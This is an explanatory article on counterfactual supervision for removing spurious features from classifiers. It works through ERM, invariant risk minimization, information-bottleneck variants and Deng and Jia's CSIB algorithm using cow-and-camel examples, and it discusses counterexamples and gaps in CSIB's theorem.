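# Counterfactual supervision for removing spurious features from classifiers

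## Spurious features, environments and counterfactual examples

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph or "positive" to a film review. People usually build one by fitting it to labelled examples, a process that favours any pattern that predicts the labels in those examples, even if the pattern has nothing to do with what the label means. Counterfactual supervision is a family of methods for removing these unrelated patterns. Someone changes part of an example, such as the ground under a cow, judges whether the correct label has changed, and uses the answer in training.

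The usual example of a spurious feature comes from a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), where most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures and most photographs of camels in deserts. A neural network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then misclassifies a cow photographed at the beach.

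That network is hypothetical, but real classifiers fail in the same way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image recognizer photographs of cows in different places. For a cow in a pasture, its labels included "cow" at 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels described water and seashore, and none named an animal. They then measured the effect systematically with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on images from ten locations mislabelled 19% of images from those locations and 41% of images from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. The background does not explain all of it either, because the error still more than doubled, from 8% to 20%, when the researchers cropped each image to a box around the animal.

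### What ordinary training rewards

Suppose a training set holds 500 cows and 500 camels, and the classifier later meets a second collection in which the backgrounds have swapped.

| Photographs | Training | Swapped | Answer of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 25 | right |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 475 | wrong |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 475 | wrong |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 25 | right |
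| **Accuracy of that rule** | **95%** | **5%** | |

A 95% match is not extreme. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a set of small synthetic problems, includes a cow-and-camel problem in which the background matches the animal 95% to 99% of the time. Its background features are 100 times the scale of the animal features, which makes the background easier to learn.

Now give the background a competitor. Say the network can read the animal's shape correctly in nine photographs out of ten, whatever the ground; in the tenth the animal is half hidden. A shape-only rule scores 90% in both collections, and ordinary training still prefers the background. That training is empirical risk minimization (ERM): among the available classifiers f, pick the one with the lowest average loss on the n training examples,

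(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a penalty for a bad answer. If each mistake costs 1, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and the shape rule 0.10. Letting the classifier read both does not help. If the shape errors fall independently of the background, grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1 while a camel shape favours "camel" by only 9 to 1, so the best classifier for the training data sides with the ground whenever the two conflict. More photographs of the same sort would only make it surer.

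Each of the two collections is an environment, meaning a source or setting of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of classifier f in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a classifier by its largest Rᵉ(f) over all the environments of interest, including ones absent from training. Good performance in those absent from training is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. The worst-case loss is 0.95 for the background rule and 0.10 for the shape rule, so this criterion reverses their order.

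Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define an invariant feature as one for which the probability of the label, given the feature, is the same in every environment considered. For a spurious feature, that probability can change. In the same table, grass is spurious because cows make up 95% of the photographs with grass in the training collection but 5% in the swapped one. Cow shape is invariant because cows make up 90% of the photographs with a cow-shaped animal in both collections. Deng and Jia also call invariant features causal, because in their model those features determine the label. The definition depends on the environments considered, so grass would count as invariant if the mix of grass and sand never varied.

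### Two kinds of edit

A counterfactual example is a version of an input with one aspect changed and the rest kept: this same cow, in the same pose and light, standing on sand. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, write Y(Z = z) for the label an image would have if someone set its feature Z to the value z. They then measure how far a feature is from being spurious by the probability

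P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y).

This quantity is how often adding the feature to images that have neither the feature nor the label also makes the label apply. In the paper's example, adding grass to a picture without a dog never makes it a picture of a dog, but adding a dog's face does.

A **label-changing edit** alters an invariant feature, so the true label changes, as when a camel replaces a cow standing in a pasture. A **label-keeping edit** alters only a spurious feature, so the true label stays the same, as when dunes replace the pasture behind the cow. Together, the edits show which features matter to the label and which do not. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes the corresponding tests for a finished classifier. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the true label and checks whether the prediction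 flips. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

Both kinds of edit need somebody who knows the right answer and can make the change cleanly. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" constant, which even a fluent writer would struggle to do. They also warn that edits can introduce new spurious features. A cow pasted onto a beach may have a faint outline that a classifier can learn to use.

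### When two features predict the label equally well

If we remove the 50 exceptions from the training table, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. If the shape is also always readable, four simple rules fit the data without error. Their predictions differ only on photographs that the collection lacks.

| Answer "cow" if … | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| the animal is cow-shaped | cow | camel |
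| the ground is grass | camel | cow |
| both hold | camel | camel |
| either holds | cow | cow |

If every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, four rules for labeling a photograph "cow" fit the data equally well: the animal is cow-shaped, the ground is grass, both hold, or either holds. More photographs of the same sort would not eliminate any of them. A label-keeping edit that puts the cow on sand eliminates "the ground is grass" and "both hold", because the correct label is still "cow". A label-changing edit that replaces the cow with a camel on grass also eliminates "either holds", leaving only the shape rule. This is why Feder and colleagues treat counterfactual examples as a direct remedy for missing data.

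Wang and Jordan give the problem in a general form. If one feature is an exact function of the others throughout the observed data, then the difference between the feature and that function is zero on every observed input, and a classifier can include any multiple of the difference without fitting the data any worse. For the cows, let s be +1 for a cow shape and −1 for a camel shape, let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let the classifier answer "cow" when the score

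s + α(b − s)

is positive. In training b always equals s, so every α gives identical scores, from α = 0 (shape only) to α = 1. The edited cow on sand has s = 1 and b = −1, hence a score of 1 − 2α. Learning that it is a cow forces α below ½.

One counterfactual label therefore removes only half the range of α. A classifier with α = 0.4 labels the edited photograph correctly but still uses the background. Removing the rest of the range requires a training constraint beyond correct labels. Feder and colleagues describe one option, which is to penalize the difference between the two predictions in a pair. Here the original scores 1 and the edited version scores 1 − 2α, so the difference is 2α, which is zero only when the background has no weight.

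*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that a single dataset can reveal spurious features, because real correlations are seldom perfect. If grass appears in only 80% of cow photographs, then requiring rules to hold in every example is enough to rule out grass as the meaning of "cow". The paper acknowledges that label noise is a problem for this approach, since a few images labelled "cow" with no cow in them would also rule out the features of cows.

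Large networks add a second difficulty, because they can fit the exceptions without learning to ignore the spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with water and land backgrounds, so that bird and background matched in about 95% of images. Their ERM network classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy was only 60.0% on new images from its worst combination of bird and background, probably because it had memorized the exceptions.

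Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is another way to avoid spurious features. It uses data from several environments to find features on which one classifier is optimal in all of them. It is sometimes combined with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features carry about the input. Counterfactual labels do not require several environments, and Deng and Jia's algorithm, CSIB, can work with one.

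### Not using a feature and not containing it

Most classifiers in this literature have two parts. A feature extractor Φ turns the input x into a vector of features Φ(x), called the representation, and a final classifier w, often a single linear layer, turns that vector into a label. The full classifier is f = w∘Φ. If w gives the background no weight, the classifier does not use it, though the representation may still contain it. If Φ never computes the background, the representation does not contain it and no final classifier can use it, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

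Researchers test these two claims differently. They measure accuracy under a changed correlation, as in the swapped collection, to see whether the classifier uses the background. They check whether the representation contains the background by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict "grass" or "sand" from Φ(x).

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% on the harder type of bird. The network had learned features of the bird, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

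That suggests a repair that takes little compute: keep Φ, discard w, and fit a new w on a small set in which all combinations are equally common. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues did this on Waterbirds in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) and raised accuracy on the worst combination from 68.8% to 91.1%. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes such gains to a large fall in the weight on spurious neurons relative to the others. But Φ does not change, so it still encodes the background. Izmailov and colleagues used a probe to recover the background from a Waterbirds network with ordinary ERM training, with about 91% accuracy even on the worst combination. This may be harmless for the current task, but fitting a new final layer to skewed data later can restore the dependence on the background.

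The repair also requires Φ to have learned the right features, and for Waterbirds it learned many of them in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% by adding a new final layer to a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, without training Φ on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues studied a harder case, with images that pair a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the vehicle's features could no longer be recovered with high accuracy.

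A probe can score well even when the representation lacks the feature being probed. Suppose a representation encodes the animal's shape perfectly and nothing else. On the original training table, a probe that answers "grass" for every cow shape is right 95% of the time. Kumar and colleagues proved a stronger result for probes that maximize the margin between classes. Such a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the target feature is present and sufficient for perfect accuracy. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise reports linear probes that score well while relying heavily on correlates of their target. Testing the probe separately on each combination of animal and background can reveal this reliance on correlates. A shape-only probe would get every cow on sand wrong, so the 91% accuracy on the worst combination is good evidence that the Waterbirds representation contains the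 background.

### Average and worst group accuracy

Ordinary accuracy hides most of this, because test data usually have the same skew as the training data. The usual remedy is to divide the test set into groups by class and spurious feature and measure accuracy on each group separately. Suppose a trained network has the following accuracies.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 47.5% | 99% |
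| Cow on sand | 2.5% | 60% |
| Camel on grass | 2.5% | 70% |
| Camel on sand | 47.5% | 99% |

The classifier's accuracy is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the unweighted mean of the four figures, (99 + 60 + 70 + 99)/4 = 82%. Worst group accuracy (WGA) is the smallest figure, 60%. The example is invented but modelled on Waterbirds, where the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues had 97.3% average and 60.0% worst group accuracy. The smallest group in that dataset, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would have an AGA of 50%, the same as random guessing, and a WGA of zero.

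AGA is the accuracy to expect in an environment where all four groups are equally common. WGA is the lowest accuracy to expect in any mixture of the groups, because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies. WGA therefore matches the worst-case measure of Arjovsky and colleagues, but only for environments made up of these four groups, which don't include examples such as a cow on snow.

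Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use AGA as their main measure and also report WGA. In several of their datasets, the groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the training data, so a classifier that used only the spurious feature would reach 98% ordinary accuracy on it. Both measures require labels for the background as well as the animal, and enough test images in the rare groups. If the test set has only ten images of cows on sand, one image changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points.

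## Why data from several environments may not be enough

Photographs from a place where the backgrounds differ carry information that more photographs from the same place do not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this information without asking anyone to edit an image or name the spurious feature. It chooses a representation Φ and a final classifier w that

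minimize (1/|E|) Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̃∘Φ) over w̃, for every e in E,

where E is the set of training environments. The constraint means that refitting the final classifier to any single environment would not lower the loss there. Without it, the objective is ordinary training on the pooled data.

Suppose the training environments are the two collections of cows and camels described earlier, which have opposite backgrounds. If Φ computes only the background, the best final classifier predicts "cow" for grass in one collection and "camel" for grass in the other, so no single w satisfies the constraint. If Φ computes only the animal's shape, the same w is best in both.

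*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) works through a numerical example from the original IRM paper. A target Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, X₁ and the noise each have variance e², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The value of e varies between environments. The best linear prediction from both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(e² + 1) and X₂ the weight e²/(e² + 1), so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 when e = 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 when e = 2. A prediction from X₁ alone has weight 1 in every environment, so IRM keeps X₁ and drops X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM succeeds for linear regression of this kind with d input dimensions if it has more than 2d sufficiently varied environments.

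### Many classifiers satisfy the constraint

Classification is harder, because a classifier can give a spurious feature some weight without making a single training error. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show this with a problem equivalent to the cow score used earlier,

(1 − α)s + αb,

where, as before, s is the animal's shape (+1 for a cow) and b the background (+1 for grass). Like the edited cow on sand, training examples in which animal and background disagree rule out only values of α of ½ or more. Every remaining classifier makes no errors in any environment, so refitting cannot improve it and it satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss counts mistakes. Even infinitely many environments of this sort would leave the whole range of α open.

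The leftover weight is harmless while b stays at +1 or −1. But if a new environment has sand so bright that b = −3, a classifier with α = 0.4 gives a cow the score 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and classifies it as a camel. Ahuja and colleagues proved more generally that ERM and IRM both succeed if the training data cover every combination of feature values that can occur later, but both fail if the spurious features can take new values.

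### Adding an information bottleneck

Their remedy, IB-IRM, adds an information bottleneck. Among the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint and have an average loss of at most r, it picks the one whose features have the least entropy. In the form that Deng and Jia use, the objective is to

minimize Σ H(Φ(Xᵉ)), subject to (1/|E|) Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) ≤ r and the IRM constraint.

The entropy of a discrete variable Z is H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z), a measure in bits of how uncertain its value is. A constant has entropy 0, a fair coin 1 and a fair die about 2.58. Entropy can stand in for the information that the features carry about the input, which is

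I(X; Φ(X)) = H(Φ(X)) − H(Φ(X) | X).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the features once the input is known. Φ is a deterministic function of the input, so that term is zero and the information equals the entropy.

If the background matches the animal 90% of the time, shape and background together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, while each alone has 1 bit. Using background alone gives a 10% error rate, which exceeds r if r is set to zero. The bottleneck therefore selects shape alone, and would do so even without the invariance constraint. Dropping that constraint gives a simpler method, IB-ERM.

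Ahuja and colleagues also describe a problem where the bottleneck alone selects the wrong feature. The label is whether two coin flips differ, with some noise added. A spurious feature predicts the label more accurately than the two flips do and has less entropy, so the bottleneck favors it. However, its accuracy varies between environments, so the invariance constraint excludes it if the loss depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its mistakes.

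Which methods succeed depends on whether the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label. If they do, as when people label animals by their shape, Ahuja and colleagues proved under their assumptions that IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed while ERM and IRM fail. If they do not, IRM and IB-IRM succeed in the regression setting, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. On the cow-and-camel problem from the linear unit tests, with three training environments, ERM and IRM had test errors of 42% and 45%, and both bottleneck methods had test errors of 0%.

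Training with these objectives requires approximations. Ahuja and colleagues replace the IRM constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the final classifier, which is zero when no small change to that classifier would reduce that environment's loss. They also replace entropy with variance, because the Gaussian has the most entropy of any continuous variable with a given variance, so a small variance limits entropy. But reducing variance doesn't always reduce entropy. For example, halving every value of a discrete feature cuts its variance to a quarter but leaves its entropy unchanged.

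### What the test environments must have in common with training

Deng and Jia study these methods in a linear model that they take from Ahuja and colleagues:

Y = 1(w\*·Z_inv) ⊕ N, X = S(Z_inv, Z_spu).

Z_inv and Z_spu are the invariant and spurious features. The function 1(·) gives 1 when its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so w\* defines a flat boundary between the classes. N is label noise, which flips the label with probability q < ½. The matrix S mixes the features into the input X. S is invertible, so X keeps all the information in the features, but the training algorithm receives only X and Y and must find the invariant part itself. A new environment can change how both kinds of feature are distributed and how they relate to each other, but not S or the probability of the label given Z_inv. A classifier that applies the true boundary therefore has error q in every environment.

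No deterministic algorithm can guarantee this error rate if the test environments can be any that the model permits. Ahuja and colleagues proved this for training data whose invariant features are bounded and never lie on the true boundary. Several boundaries then fit the training data equally well. Suppose the invariant features are (1, 0) for every cow and (−1, 0) for every camel. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both separate them, but they give a new animal at (1, −2) scores of 1 and −0.4, and therefore different labels. Whichever boundary an algorithm returns, the true boundary could be a different one, and a test environment could consist entirely of animals on which the two disagree.

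Ahuja and colleagues avoid this by assuming support overlap: every value of the invariant features that occurs in a test environment also occurs in some training environment, though the proportions may differ. Deng and Jia make the weaker assumption that every linear classifier of the invariant features with the lowest possible error on the pooled training data also has the lowest possible error in each test environment. A test animal at (1, −2) violates both assumptions. Test animals at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) violate support overlap but satisfy the weaker assumption, because any line that separates the training points also separates these.

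Either assumption protects a classifier that already uses only the invariant features. Neither ensures that training will find those features.

### A spurious feature that satisfies both objectives

Deng and Jia's main counterexample has one invariant feature and one spurious feature. The invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus noise, and the true label is 1 when the invariant feature is positive. The table leaves out label noise.

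| Environment | Spurious feature | Noise added | Invariant feature | True label | Label predicted from the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training B | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

A predictor that answers 1 when the spurious feature is positive has error q in both training environments. This is the lowest possible error, so refitting cannot improve the predictor and it satisfies the IRM constraint. Within each training environment, the spurious feature is constant and has an entropy of 0, while the invariant feature takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of 1 bit. IB-IRM therefore selects the spurious feature. Pooling the environments before measuring entropy would not help, because the spurious feature would have an entropy of 1 bit and the invariant feature 2 bits.

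In the test environment, the predictor always predicts 1. Half the examples have a negative invariant feature, so its error is 0.5 with or without label noise. The invariant feature values −1 and 3 both occurred in training, so support overlap holds and the failure must have another cause.

One counterfactual label would show that the predictor's spurious rule is wrong. For example, someone could keep the invariant feature at 3, change the spurious feature from 2 to −2, and report that the label is still 1. Deng and Jia's algorithm, CSIB, relies on such labels.

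In the other counterexample, the spurious feature depends on the label. It is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −0.5 or 0.5 in the other, and its sign predicts every training label. The invariant feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, so it has 2.58 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for the spurious feature. In the test environment, the spurious feature's sign is reversed relative to the label, so a predictor that uses it gets every test example wrong.

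### Why this is likely with few environments

Deng and Jia generalize the counterexamples in a theorem. Suppose that the invariant features are bounded and separable and satisfy support overlap, that a flat boundary separates the spurious features of the two classes across all the training environments, and that the invariant features have more entropy than the spurious features in each environment. Then ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, whatever the loss threshold. They fail because some classifier that uses only spurious features makes no training errors, so it is optimal in every environment and satisfies the IRM constraint. The bottleneck methods select it because it has lower entropy.

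For ERM and IRM, which have no entropy term, this argument shows only that the spurious classifier is among the best solutions to the training objective. Training may still find another that generalizes better. On a synthetic problem where the invariant feature is again the spurious feature plus noise, Deng and Jia's test error for IRM fell from 50% to zero when they tried ten hyperparameter settings instead of three, while the error for IB-ERM stayed at 50%.

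In high dimensions, spurious features are usually separable. A linear classifier on o spurious dimensions has o weights, and o points in general position give only o equations, so some choice of weights fits any labelling of the points. If the spurious features take one random value per class in each environment, n environments supply 2n points, so the classes are very likely to be separable when n is below o/2. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, this covers any number of environments below 500. Deng and Jia tested separability by drawing o random points with random labels, for values of o between 100 and 10,000, and a linear classifier fitted them perfectly in all 100 runs.

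Real backgrounds vary within an environment, which adds points and makes separation harder. A cow on exactly the same sand as the camels would make it impossible. Whether the entropy condition holds also depends on the data. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) assumes roughly the opposite, that within a class the invariant features vary less than the spurious ones. That is plausible for handwritten digits in many colours, but less so for animals in many poses on plain grass.

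### When invariance training works

A later paper, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026), examines which sets of measured variables predict the label in the same way in every environment. Under suitable conditions, these are all the sets that contain every direct cause of the label and none of its effects, so the direct causes are only the smallest of many invariant sets. The environments must also disturb the relation between the label and its effects, or a set containing an effect can pass as invariant. They must shift the causes too, or a set that lacks one of them can pass.

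Patel adds that invariance is meaningful only for feature values that the environments share. In both of Deng and Jia's counterexamples, the training environments have no spurious values in common, so there is nothing to compare.

The amount of variation between environments therefore matters more than the number of environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear model that if the relation between the spurious features and the label is identical in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. If the relation varies in enough directions, the number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the variation, so halving the variation quadruples the number required. One sufficient condition for identification requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, though fewer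 can be enough if the spurious variation has a simple structure. In a simulation in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), adding environments that differed improved an invariance method but helped regression on the pooled data only a little.

Zhou and colleagues also compared IRM with ERM on three image datasets: coloured digits, celebrity faces (CelebA) and Waterbirds. The figures are worst-case accuracies.

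| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

IRM is ahead throughout, but the table is weak evidence that diversity is the reason. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting also removes the shared spurious correlation, which helps ERM as well. For the digits, the "low diversity" setting has no diversity, so IRM's lead there must come from something other than differences between environments.

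Other comparisons are less favourable. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports that follow-up research found IRM and its variants improve on ERM only when the test environment is similar enough to the training ones. In *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), IB-ERM averaged 82.9% against 84.1% for ERM on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, the scores were 74.3% and 74.5%. Lopez-Paz now says there is limited evidence that IRM beats ERM. He blames the difficulty of the nested optimization and the use of class labels, which contain little information about how a classifier reached its answer.

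Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* that a classifier probably cannot be made robust without some knowledge of which features are spurious. If one feature causes the label and the label causes another, both features predict the label, and the data alone don't show that the second is unreliable. The researchers propose supplying knowledge of the spurious features as pairs of inputs that differ only in those features, such as X-rays of the same patient from two machines, and requiring the same prediction for both. In the ideal linear case, each pair eliminates one spurious feature.

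## CSIB: removing features round by round

Someone must already know which features are spurious to build the pairs that Bai and colleagues propose. Deng and Jia's algorithm, Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck (CSIB), needs less knowledge in advance. It first learns the lowest-entropy features that predict the training labels. A person then labels two edited versions of one training example, which shows whether those features affect the true label. If they don't, the algorithm removes them from the input and starts again on what is left.

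### One round

CSIB assumes the linear model described earlier, in which a matrix S mixes invariant and spurious features into the input. The feature extractor Φ is also a matrix, with one row for each learned feature and one column for each input dimension. A round has five steps.

1. Train a predictor with IB-ERM, which picks the Φ with the lowest entropy among those whose average training error is at most r.
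2. Separate the directions in input space that affect Φ(x) from those that do not.
3. Make two edited copies of a training example x. Both keep the example's position along the unused directions. Along every used direction, one copy has the value −M and the other has M, where M is a large number.
4. Get the true label of each copy from a person.
5. If the labels agree, remove the used directions from all the data and return to step 1. If they differ, stop and return the current predictor.

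Step 2 uses singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as

Φ = UΛVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the input space. If Φ has rank k, the first k columns, V₁, are the used directions. Moving x along any of the remaining columns, V₂, leaves Φ(x) unchanged. For instance, if Φ computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, the used direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the unused one is (0.8, −0.6). A step of length 1 along the unused direction changes Φ(x) by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

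The edited copies are therefore

x⁻ = V₂V₂ᵀx − M·V₁1 and x⁺ = V₂V₂ᵀx + M·V₁1,

where 1 is a column of k ones. Removing the used directions means replacing every input x with V₂ᵀx, which has k fewer dimensions. In later rounds the edited copies would have too few dimensions for anyone to label, so the algorithm fills in the missing values from the original example.

The reasoning behind step 5 is that a huge change to every feature the predictor uses should change the label if any of those features is invariant. If the label stays the same, the predictor must have been using only spurious features.

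The algorithm needs few labels. Each removal eliminates at least one dimension, so if there are o spurious dimensions and the algorithm removes only those, it finishes within o + 1 rounds and uses at most 2(o + 1) labels. For five spurious dimensions, that is at most 12 labels, though each round also requires training a new predictor.

CSIB can also work with a single environment, because the edits supply variation that the data lack. Zhou and colleagues note that some spurious directions can stay almost unchanged across environments, even when the environments differ greatly overall. The edits move an example from −M to M along a direction, so they supply variation in that direction whether or not the environments do.

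### Two rounds on the first counterexample

In Deng and Jia's first counterexample, the invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus noise, and the spurious feature alone predicts every training label. Suppose the input lists the two features, so S is the identity matrix, and the example chosen for editing has an invariant feature of 3 and a spurious feature of 2.

| Round | Feature used | First copy (invariant, spurious) | Second copy (invariant, spurious) | True labels | Result |
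|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spurious | (3, −M) | (3, M) | 1 and 1 | Remove the feature |
| 2 | Invariant | (−M, 2) | (M, 2) | 0 and 1 | Stop |

IB-ERM picks the spurious feature in round 1 because it has less entropy. In round 2 only the invariant feature is left. The final predictor has a test error of q, the rate of label noise, compared with 0.5 for the round 1 predictor. Without the counterfactual labels, there would be no reason to continue past round 1, since the first predictor already has the lowest possible training error.

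Any positive M works in this example, but in general M must be large enough to outweigh the contribution of the unused directions. If the predictor had used the sum of the two features, the unused direction would be their difference, and the two edited copies would have invariant features of 0.5 − M/√2 and 0.5 + M/√2. With M = 0.5, both are positive, so the labels agree and the algorithm removes the sum. That leaves only the difference, which is pure noise in this problem. Any M above 0.71 avoids this mistake.

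In the published reviews of Deng and Jia's paper, a reviewer asked why M matters and how to compute it. The final algorithm still requires only that M be much greater than zero. Even a very large M fails if the directions Φ uses cancel out. For example, if the label depends on the difference between two invariant features and Φ uses each separately, setting both to −M or both to M leaves the difference at zero.

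### What the theorem promises

Deng and Jia's theorem says that CSIB achieves the lowest possible worst-case error over the test environments if r equals q. It requires the invariant features to be bounded and never to lie on the true boundary. It also uses their weaker substitute for support overlap, described earlier. The training data must follow one of three patterns:

- The spurious features are a linear function of the invariant features, plus noise.
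- The invariant features are a linear function of the spurious features, plus noise, as in the first counterexample.
- The spurious features depend on the label, as in the second counterexample.

The theorem also assumes that a flat boundary separates the spurious features by label, although the proof uses this only for the second pattern.

Setting r equal to q requires the rate of label noise, which people rarely know. If r is too low, no predictor based on the invariant features qualifies. If it is too high, predictors that make avoidable mistakes also qualify.

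Even after a revision, one reviewer objected that the paper rests on a faulty premise, because they thought it implausible that the training and test values of the invariant features would not overlap at all. That objection concerns the weaker assumption and does not affect the case for counterfactual labels, because the older methods fail in both counterexamples even though support overlap holds.

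### Features that are partly spurious

The labels in step 4 show only whether the used directions contain something that determines the label, not whether they contain anything else. For example, a predictor could compute the cow score as (1 − α)s + αb, where s is the animal's shape and b is the background. With α = 0.99, it relies almost entirely on the background, but a large enough M still changes the shape from camel to cow. The labels then differ, so the algorithm stops and keeps the predictor.

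The guarantee therefore depends on step 1 never returning such a mixture. Deng and Jia's proof rules mixtures out by comparing entropies. In the simplest case of the first pattern, z_spu = z_inv + W, where W is independent noise with a mean of zero. A mixture with weights a and b is then

a·z_inv + b·z_spu = (a + b)·z_inv + b·W.

The mixture has to classify the training data correctly for every value of W, so it would also be correct with W replaced by its mean of zero. That leaves (a + b)·z_inv, which uses only the invariant feature. It also has less entropy than the mixture, because adding independent noise to a bounded variable raises its entropy, so IB-ERM would have chosen it instead. For example, if z_inv is 3 or −3 and W is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, then z_inv has 1 bit of entropy and z_inv + z_spu has 2 bits.

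In the second pattern, by contrast, a mixture has more entropy than a purely spurious feature, so IB-ERM returns the spurious feature, and the counterfactual labels show that it is spurious. This works as long as the spurious features alone predict every training label, which may no longer be true after a removal.

Consider one invariant feature z = u + v + W, where the spurious features are u = ±4 and v = ±1, the noise is W = ±1, and all the signs are independent and equally likely. The label is the sign of z, which always matches the sign of u. S is again the identity.

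| Round | Features available | Lowest-entropy predictor | Entropy | True labels of the two copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, u, v | u | 1 bit | Same | Remove u |
| 2 | z, v | z − v | 2 bits | Different | Stop |

In round 2, z alone has 2.5 bits of entropy. Subtracting v cancels some of z's variation and lowers the entropy to 2 bits, so IB-ERM selects the mixture z − v. The labels of the edited copies differ because the mixture contains z, and the algorithm stops. In a test environment where v is 10 whenever z is 4, the score is −6 and the prediction is wrong. This example meets all the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is false as stated. It needs a further condition, such as having only one spurious dimension, so that nothing spurious remains after the first removal.

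The proof has a different gap for the third pattern. It assumes that the noise in the spurious features averages zero within each class. Any weighted sum of the spurious features then averages zero in both classes, so no threshold on it can separate the classes. This assumption excludes the second counterexample, where the sign of the spurious feature predicts every training label.

CSIB solves that counterexample if S is the identity. The spurious feature has less entropy, so the algorithm finds and removes it first. But CSIB can fail on a simpler version. If the invariant feature is ±2 and the spurious feature is ±1, always with the same sign in training, then each feature has 1 bit of entropy, and so does every mixture that classifies correctly. IB-ERM could return z_inv + 4z_spu. CSIB would not use the counterfactual labels to reject this mixture, which would misclassify every example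 in an environment where the spurious feature's sign is reversed.

### Features that are not perpendicular

Deng and Jia's model requires only that S be invertible, but their proof treats S as orthogonal, meaning that S can rotate or reflect the features but not stretch them or change the angles between them. This matters because singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions.

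Suppose the first counterexample has the inputs

x₁ = z_inv + z_spu and x₂ = z_spu.

This S is invertible, since z_inv = x₁ − x₂, but not orthogonal. IB-ERM selects x₂, the purely spurious feature. The example with features 3 and 2 now has the input (5, 2), and its edited copies are (5, −M) and (5, M). Their invariant features are 5 + M and 5 − M, so their labels differ for any M above 5. The algorithm stops after one round with a purely spurious predictor that has a test error of 0.5.

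The edit goes wrong because the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction that changes it. Since z_spu equals x₂, a predictor reads it along (0, 1). But increasing z_spu while keeping z_inv fixed raises both inputs, which moves the example along (1, 1). The two directions coincide when S is orthogonal.

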